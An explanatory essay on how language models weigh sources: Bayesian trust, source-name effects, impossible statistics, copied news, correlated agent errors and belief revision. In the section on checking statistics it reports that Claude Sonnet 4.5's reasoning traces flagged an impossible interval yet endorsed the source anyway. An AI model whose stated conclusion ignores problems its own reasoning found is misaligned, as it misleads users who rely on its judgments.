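Suppose $t$ is 0.8, $a$ is 0.5 and the claim is unlikely, with $h$ at 0.05. The top of the fraction is 0.04 and the bottom is 0.14, so trust in the source falls from 80% to 29%. The report still raises the probability of the claim from 5% to 32%. If the claim had been likely, with $h$ at 0.9, trust in the source would have risen to 88%.

Trust falls only when $h$ is smaller than $a$, that is, when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source would be to make it. A newspaper therefore loses no credibility by printing the winning lottery numbers. Any particular set of numbers is extremely improbable, but a careless newspaper would be just as unlikely to print that set by chance. A system that trusts a source less after every improbable statement would distrust pages for giving precise, unfamiliar facts.

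The rule can also make a reader too stubborn. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince reasoned correctly from the experience he had, but the prince was still wrong. An AI system that marks down every source that contradicts its expectations could stay wrong too, so it needs to allow for some chance that its expectations are wrong.

The models Guan tested reacted to surprising statements much as Hume would expect. In one version, the better forecaster attributed the successful forecasts to reading a marked post in the water, and in another, to messages from a river spirit. The record was the same, but the better forecaster's advantage on natural explanations was 5 to 18 points smaller in the spirit version. GPT-5 even gave more credence to the other forecaster, whose forecasts had been no better than a coin toss. Some loss of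 trust is reasonable, since a strange belief about rivers may go with other strange beliefs, but it is harder to defend trusting the less accurate forecaster more.

### Judging the name on the page

A reader can judge a claim by who is making it and by whether it is coherent. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) take this distinction from Dan Sperber and colleagues, who call the capacity to evaluate what other people tell us "epistemic vigilance". Language models respond strongly to some signs of who is speaking, but not always to the right ones.

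Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the effect of a source's name alone. They gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. Because everything was fictional, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of the facts or of a particular newspaper.

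The models generally ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Within each type, the models ranked newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers higher. However, repeating a claim could reverse the ranking.

A consistent ranking of sources can still have little effect on an answer. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, attributing one table to a government body and the other to a social media user moved the probability by only 3.4 percentage points. Starting from even odds, that shift multiplies the odds by about 1.15. If the government body had a reliability of 0.9 and the user 0.65, the odds should be multiplied by nearly 5.

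Schuster and colleagues also offered the option "Can't be answered". When the sources were unnamed, this was the only sensible choice, because nothing in two conflicting tables about a fictional person shows which is correct. Yet nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. Naming the sources gives a model a reason to choose, so one that used the names well should abstain less. Most models barely changed, and several abstained slightly more. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were tested without step-by-step reasoning, so current systems may do better.

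Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a safe substitute for testing its behaviour. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers mostly favoured the same source as the models' behaviour had, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, a model's answer clearly favoured one source after its behaviour had clearly favoured the other.

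The ranking is a reasonable starting point for the Tarnbeck bridge, where it would favour the record office. It would fail as a general rule, since Schuster and colleagues say no ranking of sources is right in every context. They mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A government department is also likely to be better at recording birth dates than at judging its own performance.

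Models' ratings also depend on whether a statement sounds like its supposed author. In another of Guan's experiments, models and people rated the credibility of vague New Age statements on a seven-point scale. People gave the statements 4.34 when they were attributed to a physicist and 3.69 when they were attributed to a spiritual leader. Six models each answered in two ways, as themselves and in the role of a human participant, and in ten of these twelve cases the statements scored higher with the spiritual leader as author. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, they scored higher with the scientist as author in ten of the twelve. All the statements were meaningless, so matching the author to the style made nonsense more credible to the models. The experiment used only two statements of each kind.

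The models also responded differently to explanations of religious and scientific beliefs. When an expert called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery", people's confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models answered in those people's roles, the models' confidence fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but barely changed for religious ones.

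### Whether a system should ignore the name

A preregistered study, one whose design was public before the data came in, found a similar effect with political arguments. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes how the study put six fixed texts under different names and collected 2,976 ratings of their strength, from 0 to 1, from five chat models and a separate evaluation system. These were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two texts on US AI policy:

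| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The name made a difference of 0.28 to one argument's score and almost none to the other's, whereas a general preference for College Republicans would have raised both by a similar amount. Loi thinks the model most likely marked down an argument that CODEPINK would not be expected to make. The study had no version without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK lowered the score or College Republicans raised it. GPT-4o and the evaluation system showed little of this effect on any pair of texts.

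Loi argues that hiding names and judging each argument on its merits is right for proofs but wrong for testimony. A reader can inspect each step of a proof, so the author's identity adds nothing. But the reader can't inspect a claim about what happened inside a company, so the speaker's access, expertise and motives are part of the evidence. For example, if a tobacco executive admits a health risk, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against the executive's interests.

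The first half of the argument holds only if the reader's check is close to perfect. Suppose an expert's proofs contain an error 2% of the time and a beginner's 50%, and a reader's check catches nine errors in ten without ever rejecting a correct proof. Among proofs that pass, about 0.2% of the expert's are wrong, compared with 9% of the beginner's. Knowing who wrote a proof therefore still helps the reader judge it, and stops helping only as the check approaches certainty. How much weight to give the source depends on how much the reader has managed to verify.

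The second half is more convincing, but statements against interest are easy to fake. A web page can contain an invented or misattributed confession, and a speaker can concede a small point to win trust for a larger one. Loi accepts this and requires that the attribution be genuine, that the speaker really lose something by making the statement, and that the reader have enough context to judge both. On the open web, a system would usually have to find the original statement before giving it any extra credit.

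Most documents mix logic and arithmetic that the system can check with premises that it can't. Loi proposes that the system judge the logic and arithmetic without regard to the author, and use what it knows about the author to judge the premises. It should also keep three questions separate: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the source really said it.

The last of these explains what went wrong with the CODEPINK rating. In its written evaluation, GPT-6 Sol questioned whether the group had made the argument. The doubt was justified because the experimenters had assigned the name, but a false attribution does not make an argument weaker. The model could have reported its doubt without lowering the argument's strength score, unless a premise relied on the group's testimony.

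### Checking what the page claims

An AI system should check a source's figures even when the source's name and style seem trustworthy. Pradhan and Goley gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. One source, usually an outlier, gave either a figure alone or a figure with a description of its method. The description came with valid statistics, impossible ones or none. Each model then had to give its own estimate.

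To measure the source's pull, they compared three numbers: the model's answer $m$, the figure $s$ that the source gave, and the average $g$ of the other sources' figures. The pull is

$$\frac{m-g}{s-g}$$ A score of 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 that it followed the source. In one example, the others put retention at about 82% and an analyst put it at 49%. An estimate of 55% would score $(55-82)/(49-82)$, or 0.82.

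A reader can test one of the impossible statistics with a line of arithmetic. The source reported 75% retention among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a proportion $p$ in a sample of $n$, the usual interval is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $n = 2{,}400$, the square root is 0.0088 and the margin is 1.7 points either way. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 points. The reported width was 0.06 points, which is nearly 60 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would need a sample of about eight million.

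When the source stood alone against the other three, adding valid statistics to its description of its method increased its influence on the models. Impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. They should not have increased it at all, and arguably should have reduced it, since an analyst who reports an impossible interval has either made a serious mistake or invented it. When Pradhan and Goley asked only which source was most credible, models picked the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when the same source gave a bare figure, so they were not just drifting towards a precise number.

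When asked to review the statistics in each claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but none spotted a marketing trial's impossibly small p-value more than 23% of the time. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme arising by chance. The trial had split 14 regions into two groups of seven, which can be done in 3,432 ways, so the test could not give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The source reported 0.00003. The models also criticised every valid claim in the same review, so just asking whether something is wrong would not have separated good statistics from bad.

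In the group chat, models sometimes noticed the problem but still endorsed the source. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its reasoning traces, and it endorsed the source in about half of those. In one trace, it called the interval suspicious but decided to give the analyst's figures significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley tried to fix this with instructions. Telling models to think critically made little difference. In a second prompt, they told models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and in a third they listed the exact checks needed. This table gives the source's influence with impossible statistics, then with valid ones.

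| Model | No extra instruction | Told to verify statistics | Given the exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
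| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced general distrust and no real discernment, but their figures allow a more hopeful reading. When the models had the list of checks, the gap between their reliance on valid statistics and on impossible ones widened in all six, and for Opus it grew from 0.01 to 0.22. The models did become more discerning, though two also became more trusting and several became more suspicious of everything. Sonnet's reliance on valid statistics, for example, fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The list is still not a practical remedy, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what is wrong.

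The team also tested two of the open models with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. When the models were given a claim by itself, a probe trained on one topic could usually separate valid from impossible statistics on another. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the probe did little better than chance. The models may still have represented the difference in a form the probes could not detect, but the result fits the models' behaviour.

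This suggests checking each document separately before the system compares them. A model could extract the sample size, percentage and interval, and ordinary code could do the arithmetic, which would avoid the models' tendency to criticise valid claims too. Pradhan and Goley did not test such a system, and it would catch only errors that someone had written a check for. If a page fails, the system should not trust it more for including statistics, and should trust its other claims less.

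## Counting independent sources instead of repetitions

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that makes this condition exact. Suppose an odd number of jurors decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, their errors are independent, and each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1. If each juror is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time in a jury of three, 85% in a jury of eleven and about 99.9% in a jury of 101.

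Copying removes this benefit. If 100 jurors repeat the first juror's vote, the jury of 101 is right only as often as that juror, 65% of the time, even though its unanimous verdict looks like overwhelming evidence.

Three of the four Tarnbeck pages give 1931 and one gives 1934. Suppose each page has a reliability of 0.65 and the two years start out equally likely. If the pages are independent, each multiplies the odds on its year by 1.86. The page for 1934 cancels one of the three for 1931, which leaves odds of 1.86 × 1.86, or about 3.4 to 1, and a probability of 0.775 for 1931. If the three pages are copies of one report, there is only one report on each side, and the probability is 0.5.

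Sources that don't copy each other can still rely on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one group, the first analyst has read the firm's accounts, the second has payment data from its banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three write different, detailed arguments from the same credit-rating report. The votes look identical, but the second group has only one body of evidence.

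Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that the jury theorem's guarantee can fail when jurors share their evidence. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 75% of the time. Each juror is still right 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). But adding jurors only makes the majority better at reading the evidence, so its chance of being right approaches 80% as the jury grows and never exceeds it.

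### The effective number of sources

Most related sources fall between full independence and outright copying. A standard formula gives the number of independent sources that $k$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ correlated estimates has a variance of $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$, while the average of $n$ independent ones has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

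Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. No number of such sources can be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, trace the formula to 1985 work by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler and note that it requires normally distributed errors with the same variance and the same correlation between every pair. Estimates of a town's population might come close to meeting these conditions, but yes-or-no claims do not, so the formula is only approximate for them.

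Bara tested the effect of ignoring correlation between reports. Language-model agents read invented documents and reported what they found, and a program combined their reports as though they were independent. With one report, the program's range of likely values contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it did so only 26% of the time, because the extra reports narrowed the range without adding evidence.

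The agents also tended to misread a document in the same way. Their reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72, so by the formula, 32 readings were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Rereading a document also doesn't correct errors in the document itself.

### Repetition in the news

Copying is common in journalism. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had near-identical text at another outlet. The sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so it left out the counterparts of many copied articles.

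The team then labelled 150 of the matched pairs. Of these, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches on standard text such as login pages. Removing that text before the search eliminated most of the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

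Metales and colleagues tested whether language models count such copies as confirmation. They showed four models news reports containing lies about invented people and asked each model whether the claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the lies. This table gives the share they accepted with reports.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
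|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A model that counted sources correctly would give about the same result for three reprints as for one report. The two small open models, Llama and phi4, fell far short of this, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference to their results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash erred differently, by accepting nearly everything after a single report.

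Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. If it had only stopped counting the copies, its acceptance should have returned to about 0.64. Instead, acceptance fell to zero, and the model also rejected true claims about invented people. Part of the overreaction comes from forcing a choice between true and false. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim with the note and for 89% of the claims with a single report. It therefore treated the two cases almost alike, and "Unsure" is a sensible response to one unknown outlet.

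A wrong note can still do harm. When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.36. A false note that three reprints were independent did not raise acceptance. A system that mistakenly labels separate reporting as copying could therefore make this model doubt well-supported news.

### Repetition within a prompt

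Repetition can also outweigh a model's usual ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues put a government table in conflict with a social media user's table, then repeated the user's table under the same username. All 13 models switched to favouring the user. The repetition raised the probability of the user's answer by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 34 points when a second user supplied the identical table. Putting both usernames above a single table raised it by only 6 points. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

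Metales and colleagues, by contrast, found that three copies from one outlet did not raise Llama 3.2's acceptance of lies, while three copies from three outlets raised it to 0.71. Both teams tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, so the difference probably comes from the task. Schuster and colleagues measured small changes in probability between two conflicting answers, whereas Metales and colleagues asked for a verdict on a single uncontradicted claim. Neither result shows that the model tracks where evidence comes from.

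A stronger model can recognise that two papers share an origin and still count them as independent sources. Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested this with medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026). In one set, they paired the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, with either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of ARISE, a separate trial. When they asked GPT-5.5 directly which second paper was independent, it chose the ARISE report ten times out of ten, but when they asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration five times out of five. Two other sets of papers, on asthma and kidney disease, gave the same result.

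On two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's error from four answers in five to none, and the model still counted the independent trial separately. Repeating the same prompt five times mostly measures consistency, so this result shows only that the instruction worked on two topics.

### Finding copies and removing them

Comparing wording can identify reprints but can miss paraphrased copies. Metales and colleagues used a detector that looks for shared runs of five words. It linked 92% of reprints to their originals after the team had removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The team then had three language models paraphrase 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

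Another of their tests compares names, dates, numbers and quotations instead of wording. An independent reporter will usually add a new witness or figure, while a rewrite keeps the old ones. If fewer than 40% of the later article's details are new, the test marks it as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly marked one of 100 independent reports as a copy. But it caught 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared agency story or press release, because journalists usually add their own details.

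Bara proves that no test can, in general, distinguish copying from independent confirmation using only the text of the reports. Two surveyors who measure the same bridge separately may write the same sentence, and so may one surveyor and a copyist. In one of Bara's experiments, the number of groups that a duplicate filter found changed by 1.4 on average when the reports were reworded, but by only 0.04 when the true number of independent pieces of evidence was quadrupled.

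To tell whether sources are independent, a system needs information beyond their wording. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, ownership records and publication times. For medical papers, Krishna and colleagues used trial registration numbers. These are better evidence, because two papers with the same number report the same trial.

The rule "believe a claim once two independent sources report it" is unreliable even with a good copy detector. If the detector catches each copy 92% of the time and a liar publishes ten, the chance that it misses at least one is $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%. The missed copy then looks like a second source. The rule also rejects every true story that only one outlet has reported.

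Metales and colleagues had more success when they removed the copies and had a model judge the rest. They inserted invented claims into real news articles, used both detectors to group the copies, and showed the model one report from each group.

| Kind of lie | Share phi4 accepted, all reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 |
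| Two outlets that coordinate without copying | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The result for reprints makes the method look better than it is, because the wording detector had also been used to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. With the method, the share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by about 10 for Llama 3.2, since repetition had also been making Llama more likely to accept true claims. The method didn't help against coordinated lies, because those sources hadn't copied each other and the detectors only find copying.

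Keeping only the earliest report can also throw away useful material. A later paper on the STRIVE trial might report side effects that the first one left out. A system can avoid this by merging related reports into one record and removing only exact duplicates.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, show that the way text is divided into records affects how much weight a model gives it, even when the words stay the same. They took four 40-word excerpts from one document and presented them either as one record or as four. Splitting them raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Merging excerpts from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

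Any search system that cuts pages into passages may give a long page extra weight just because of its length. For example, a long page might supply four passages and a short page only one. The system can prevent this by grouping all the passages from a page, and from any known copies of it, under one heading before the model reads them.

Some of the effect came from formatting, however. When Liu and colleagues kept the number of record slots and the prompt length the same in both versions, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points. It also varied between models. In a test with invented product reviews, splitting one source's material into four records made three models trust it more and Mistral-7B trust it less. Grouping corrects what the model reads, but it does not guarantee that the model will weight each group correctly.

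Training is another possible remedy. Schuster and colleagues first told models that repetition should not influence their choice, which helped but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on prompts in which one table appeared twice, rewarding it for giving the same probabilities that the original model gave without the repetition.

Training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table that conflicted with a government one from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The result also held for kinds of source that were not in the training data. But the repeated tables were exact copies, so the study does not show that the training would work on rewritten articles.

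### When counting each source once is wrong

All of these remedies discount related reports, and they can discount too much. Suppose the Tarnbeck newspaper has published three articles that date the bridge to 1931. If it printed one article three times, the repeats add nothing. If three reporters each looked up a different document, the articles are worth nearly as much as three separate sources, with a small discount because the same editor could have introduced the same mistake into all three.

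Shao and colleagues calculated exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth in a simple model. The source forms a view, possibly wrong, on a yes-or-no question and then issues three reports, each of which may misstate that view. Every report has a reliability of 0.65, and the researchers varied the correlation between the reports' errors. The last column below uses their values to extend the Tarnbeck example, where one outside report of the same reliability disagrees.

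| Correlation | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the normal-error formula | Probability that the three are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

Even moderate correlation between sources removes most of the benefit of repetition. At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth. The standard formula somewhat overstates the value of additional reports at intermediate correlations, but it is close enough for most purposes because any estimate of the correlation between real web pages would be rough.

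The team then gave models six reports from two such sources, along with the reliability and the correlation, and asked for a probability. Some prompts also told the model to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability without this instruction, but followed it perfectly when it was included. When the errors were independent, following it raised their mean squared error from nearly zero to 0.044, equivalent to an error of about 21 percentage points.

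Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, tended to overcount. It treated three reports with fully duplicated content as 2.9 independent ones. The instruction made Haiku less accurate at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and more accurate at 0.6 and 1. The same instruction can therefore help or harm, depending on the sources and the model.

A gentler instruction told the models that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source can add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It was safer, since none of the four main models became noticeably less accurate with it, but it did little to correct Haiku's overcounting. Counting once therefore seems right for known copies, such as reprints of an agency story, while the gentler instruction suits reports that are related but separate.

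A real system will seldom know the correlation between its sources. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of giving exact numbers, Opus 5.5 was less precise but still reasonable. It valued three agreeing reports at 1.86 independent ones, when the correct figure was 1.70. A verbal description such as "these two outlets share an owner" may be enough for a strong model, if the system can find such information.

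### Working out reliability from agreement alone

Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate both the right answers and the sources' reliability without an answer key. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an early version in 1979 to reconcile clinicians' conflicting records of the same patients. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin and colleagues developed in the 2000s, applied a similar idea to websites. A site is trustworthy if its claims are probably true, and a claim is probably true if trustworthy sites state it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the methods update them repeatedly in turn.

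1. Treat all the sources as equally reliable.
2. Estimate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more reliable sources.
3. Estimate each source's reliability again, as the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose five sources, A to E, each date seven local events, and each event has two possible years. On six of the events, four sources agree and one differs. C, D and E are each the odd one out twice. On the seventh, the opening of the bridge, A and B give 1934, while C, D and E give 1931.

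In the first round every source has equal weight, so 1931 wins by three votes to two. A and B have now agreed with the winning answer on six events out of seven, and C, D and E on five out of seven. That makes their estimated reliabilities 0.86 and 0.71, which multiply the odds by 6 and 2.5. In the second round, A and B contribute 6 × 6 = 36 in favour of 1934, and the others contribute 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 15.6 in favour of 1931. The odds are now about 2.3 to 1 for 1934, so the minority wins. (This version picks a winner for each event to keep the arithmetic short. Dawid and Skene's method carries the probabilities forward instead.)

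The reversal makes sense if C, D and E make their mistakes independently. Now suppose that D and E copy everything from C, and that C is wrong on three of the seven events while A and B are right on all of them. All five sources agree on the other four events, but on these three C, D and E outvote A and B by three to two. After the first round, C, D and E have a perfect record, and A and B have agreed with the winner on only four of the seven events. The second round therefore gives the two accurate sources the least weight and increases the method's confidence in the wrong answers.

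A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava built a method on this idea in 2009. Two accurate sources will often agree because they are both right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Suppose two pages each have a 0.8 probability of giving the correct year, and a mistaken page is equally likely to give any of ten wrong years. The probability that both give the same wrong year is 0.004 if they are independent and 0.2 if one copies the other, which is 50 times higher. The probability that both give the correct year is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 if one copies the other, which is only 1.25 times higher.

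Without an answer key, the method has to use its own current estimates to identify mistakes. It can discount copiers when they are a minority, because their errors conflict with the other sources. But if most of the sources are copiers, the method treats their errors as correct answers, finds no shared mistakes, and doesn't discount them.

### AI agents with the same errors

This problem is now common in systems that combine several AI agents' answers to a question, because many of the agents run on the same model. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 agents built on five open models. Six ran on Llama 3.2 and got between 43% and 49% of a set of exam-style questions right. Four ran on Qwen 2.5 and got between 76% and 83% right.

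A simple majority vote was right 62% of the time on these questions. Dawid and Skene's method was right only 50% of the time, because it treated the six Llama agents' agreement as a sign of reliability. It ranked the agents in roughly the reverse order of their true accuracy. The same method beat majority voting on simulated agents with independent errors, so its poor result here came from the correlated errors.

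Berti-Equille's own method, BP-TD, splits one vote among the agents in a related group, so each of the six Llama agents gets a sixth of a vote. It identifies the groups either from the agents' underlying models or from how often the agents give the same answer. Neither approach requires knowing whether the shared answers are wrong, which avoids the circularity. BP-TD got 72% of the questions right without using an answer key, and it ranked the agents almost in order of their true accuracy. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, its advantage over majority voting was smaller, at 70.7% against 67.4%.

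Berti-Equille tested the circularity directly by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. Grouping agents by shared errors failed, with about 46% accuracy, because the false agents determined what counted as an error. Grouping them by underlying model kept accuracy at about 86%. When the false agents hid their common origin, grouping by raw agreement still achieved about 72%.

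Discounting a group helps only if the group is less accurate than the other agents. Berti-Equille tried many smaller combinations of the 13 agents. On the exam questions, BP-TD beat majority voting in 98% of the random combinations where the largest group was not the most accurate. Where the largest group was the most accurate, it lost in 84%. In another test, adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised majority voting's accuracy from 61% to 81%, while BP-TD stayed at about 71% because it discounted the copies. The copies added almost no new evidence, but they gave more votes to an agent that was usually right.

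BP-TD can't detect from the answers alone which situation it is in. Berti-Equille tested two statistics as predictors of whether discounting would help, and neither worked reliably. Using different underlying models doesn't fully solve the problem either. Berti-Equille cites evidence that more capable models make correlated errors even when their designs differ. Agents also become less independent when they read each other's answers before voting.

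Choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers worked better than any of these methods. It gave an average accuracy of 80.5% on the exam questions, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. Twenty questions are too few to measure an agent's reliability precisely, but here the best agents were more than 30 points better than the worst, so a rough test was enough to distinguish them. A system that can check its sources against a few known facts should do that before it tries to infer their reliability from how often they agree.

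## Weighing retrieved documents against the model's memory

The model's memory is also a source. It is usually older than the web pages, because it stops when training stops, and it has no author or date for a reader to look up. It is also not independent of the web. The model may have learned the Tarnbeck bridge's date from the same newspaper feature that the search found, so when memory and a page agree, the system may be counting one source twice.

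A model's memory can also hold two versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied offices that had changed hands. According to a summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), four open-weight models scored the earlier office holder above the later one in 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases analysed, even though the later name was still recoverable from memory. Adding one line with a date to the prompt restored the later name in 61% to 81% of these cases. This fix is easy, but it can't supply the name of someone who took office after the model's training ended.

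### How a new claim changes old beliefs

The standard theory of belief revision comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and its name, AGM, comes from their initials. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that includes everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set:

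- Expansion, $K+p$, adds the claim $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K\div p$, removes $p$ and enough other beliefs that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision by $p$ combines the other two operations, first removing "not $p$" and then adding $p$, so $K*p = (K\div\neg p)+p$. In AGM, revision must satisfy six basic postulates, in which $Cn$ means "all the logical consequences of".

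| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = Cn(K*p)$ | The new set includes all its own consequences |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The new set includes the new claim |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | Revision adds nothing beyond what expansion would add |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If the claim contradicts nothing, every old belief stays |
| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | A consistent claim never leaves a contradiction behind |
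| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are equivalent, $K*p = K*q$ | The wording of the claim makes no difference |

Contraction has similar postulates, plus one that many people reject. Recovery, $K \subseteq (K\div p)+p$, requires that removing a belief and then restoring it brings back everything lost. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she had a child. Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel. Similarly, a retrieval system that has discarded a page shouldn't reinstate all of the page's claims after confirming one of them elsewhere.

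The postulates don't determine which old beliefs to give up. Suppose a model remembers three things about Tarnbeck:

- $a$: the bridge opened in 1931.
- $b$: the station opened on the same day as the bridge.
- $c$: trains called at the station from the day it opened.

A page based on old timetables then reports that no train stopped at the station before 1934. If the page is right, the three beliefs can't all be true, but giving up any one of them removes the contradiction.

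| Belief given up | What follows about the bridge |
|---|---|
| $a$ | It opened in 1934 or later, together with the station |
| $b$ | It opened in 1931, some years before the station |
| $c$ | It opened in 1931 together with the station, where no train called until 1934 |

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, measured the size of a change by the number of basic statements that switch between true and false. Three statements have eight combinations of true and false, and the timetable page rules out only the one where all three are true. Of the other seven, three change one belief, three change two and one changes all three. Dalal's rule keeps the combinations with the fewest changes:

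$$(\neg a \land b \land c) \lor (a \land \neg b \land c) \lor (a \land b \land \neg c)$$

The system now believes that exactly one of its memories is wrong, but it can't tell which one. Dalal's principle of fairness forbids choosing arbitrarily among equally good repairs. The date of the bridge is therefore unsettled again, and the sensible next step is to search for the station's opening date.

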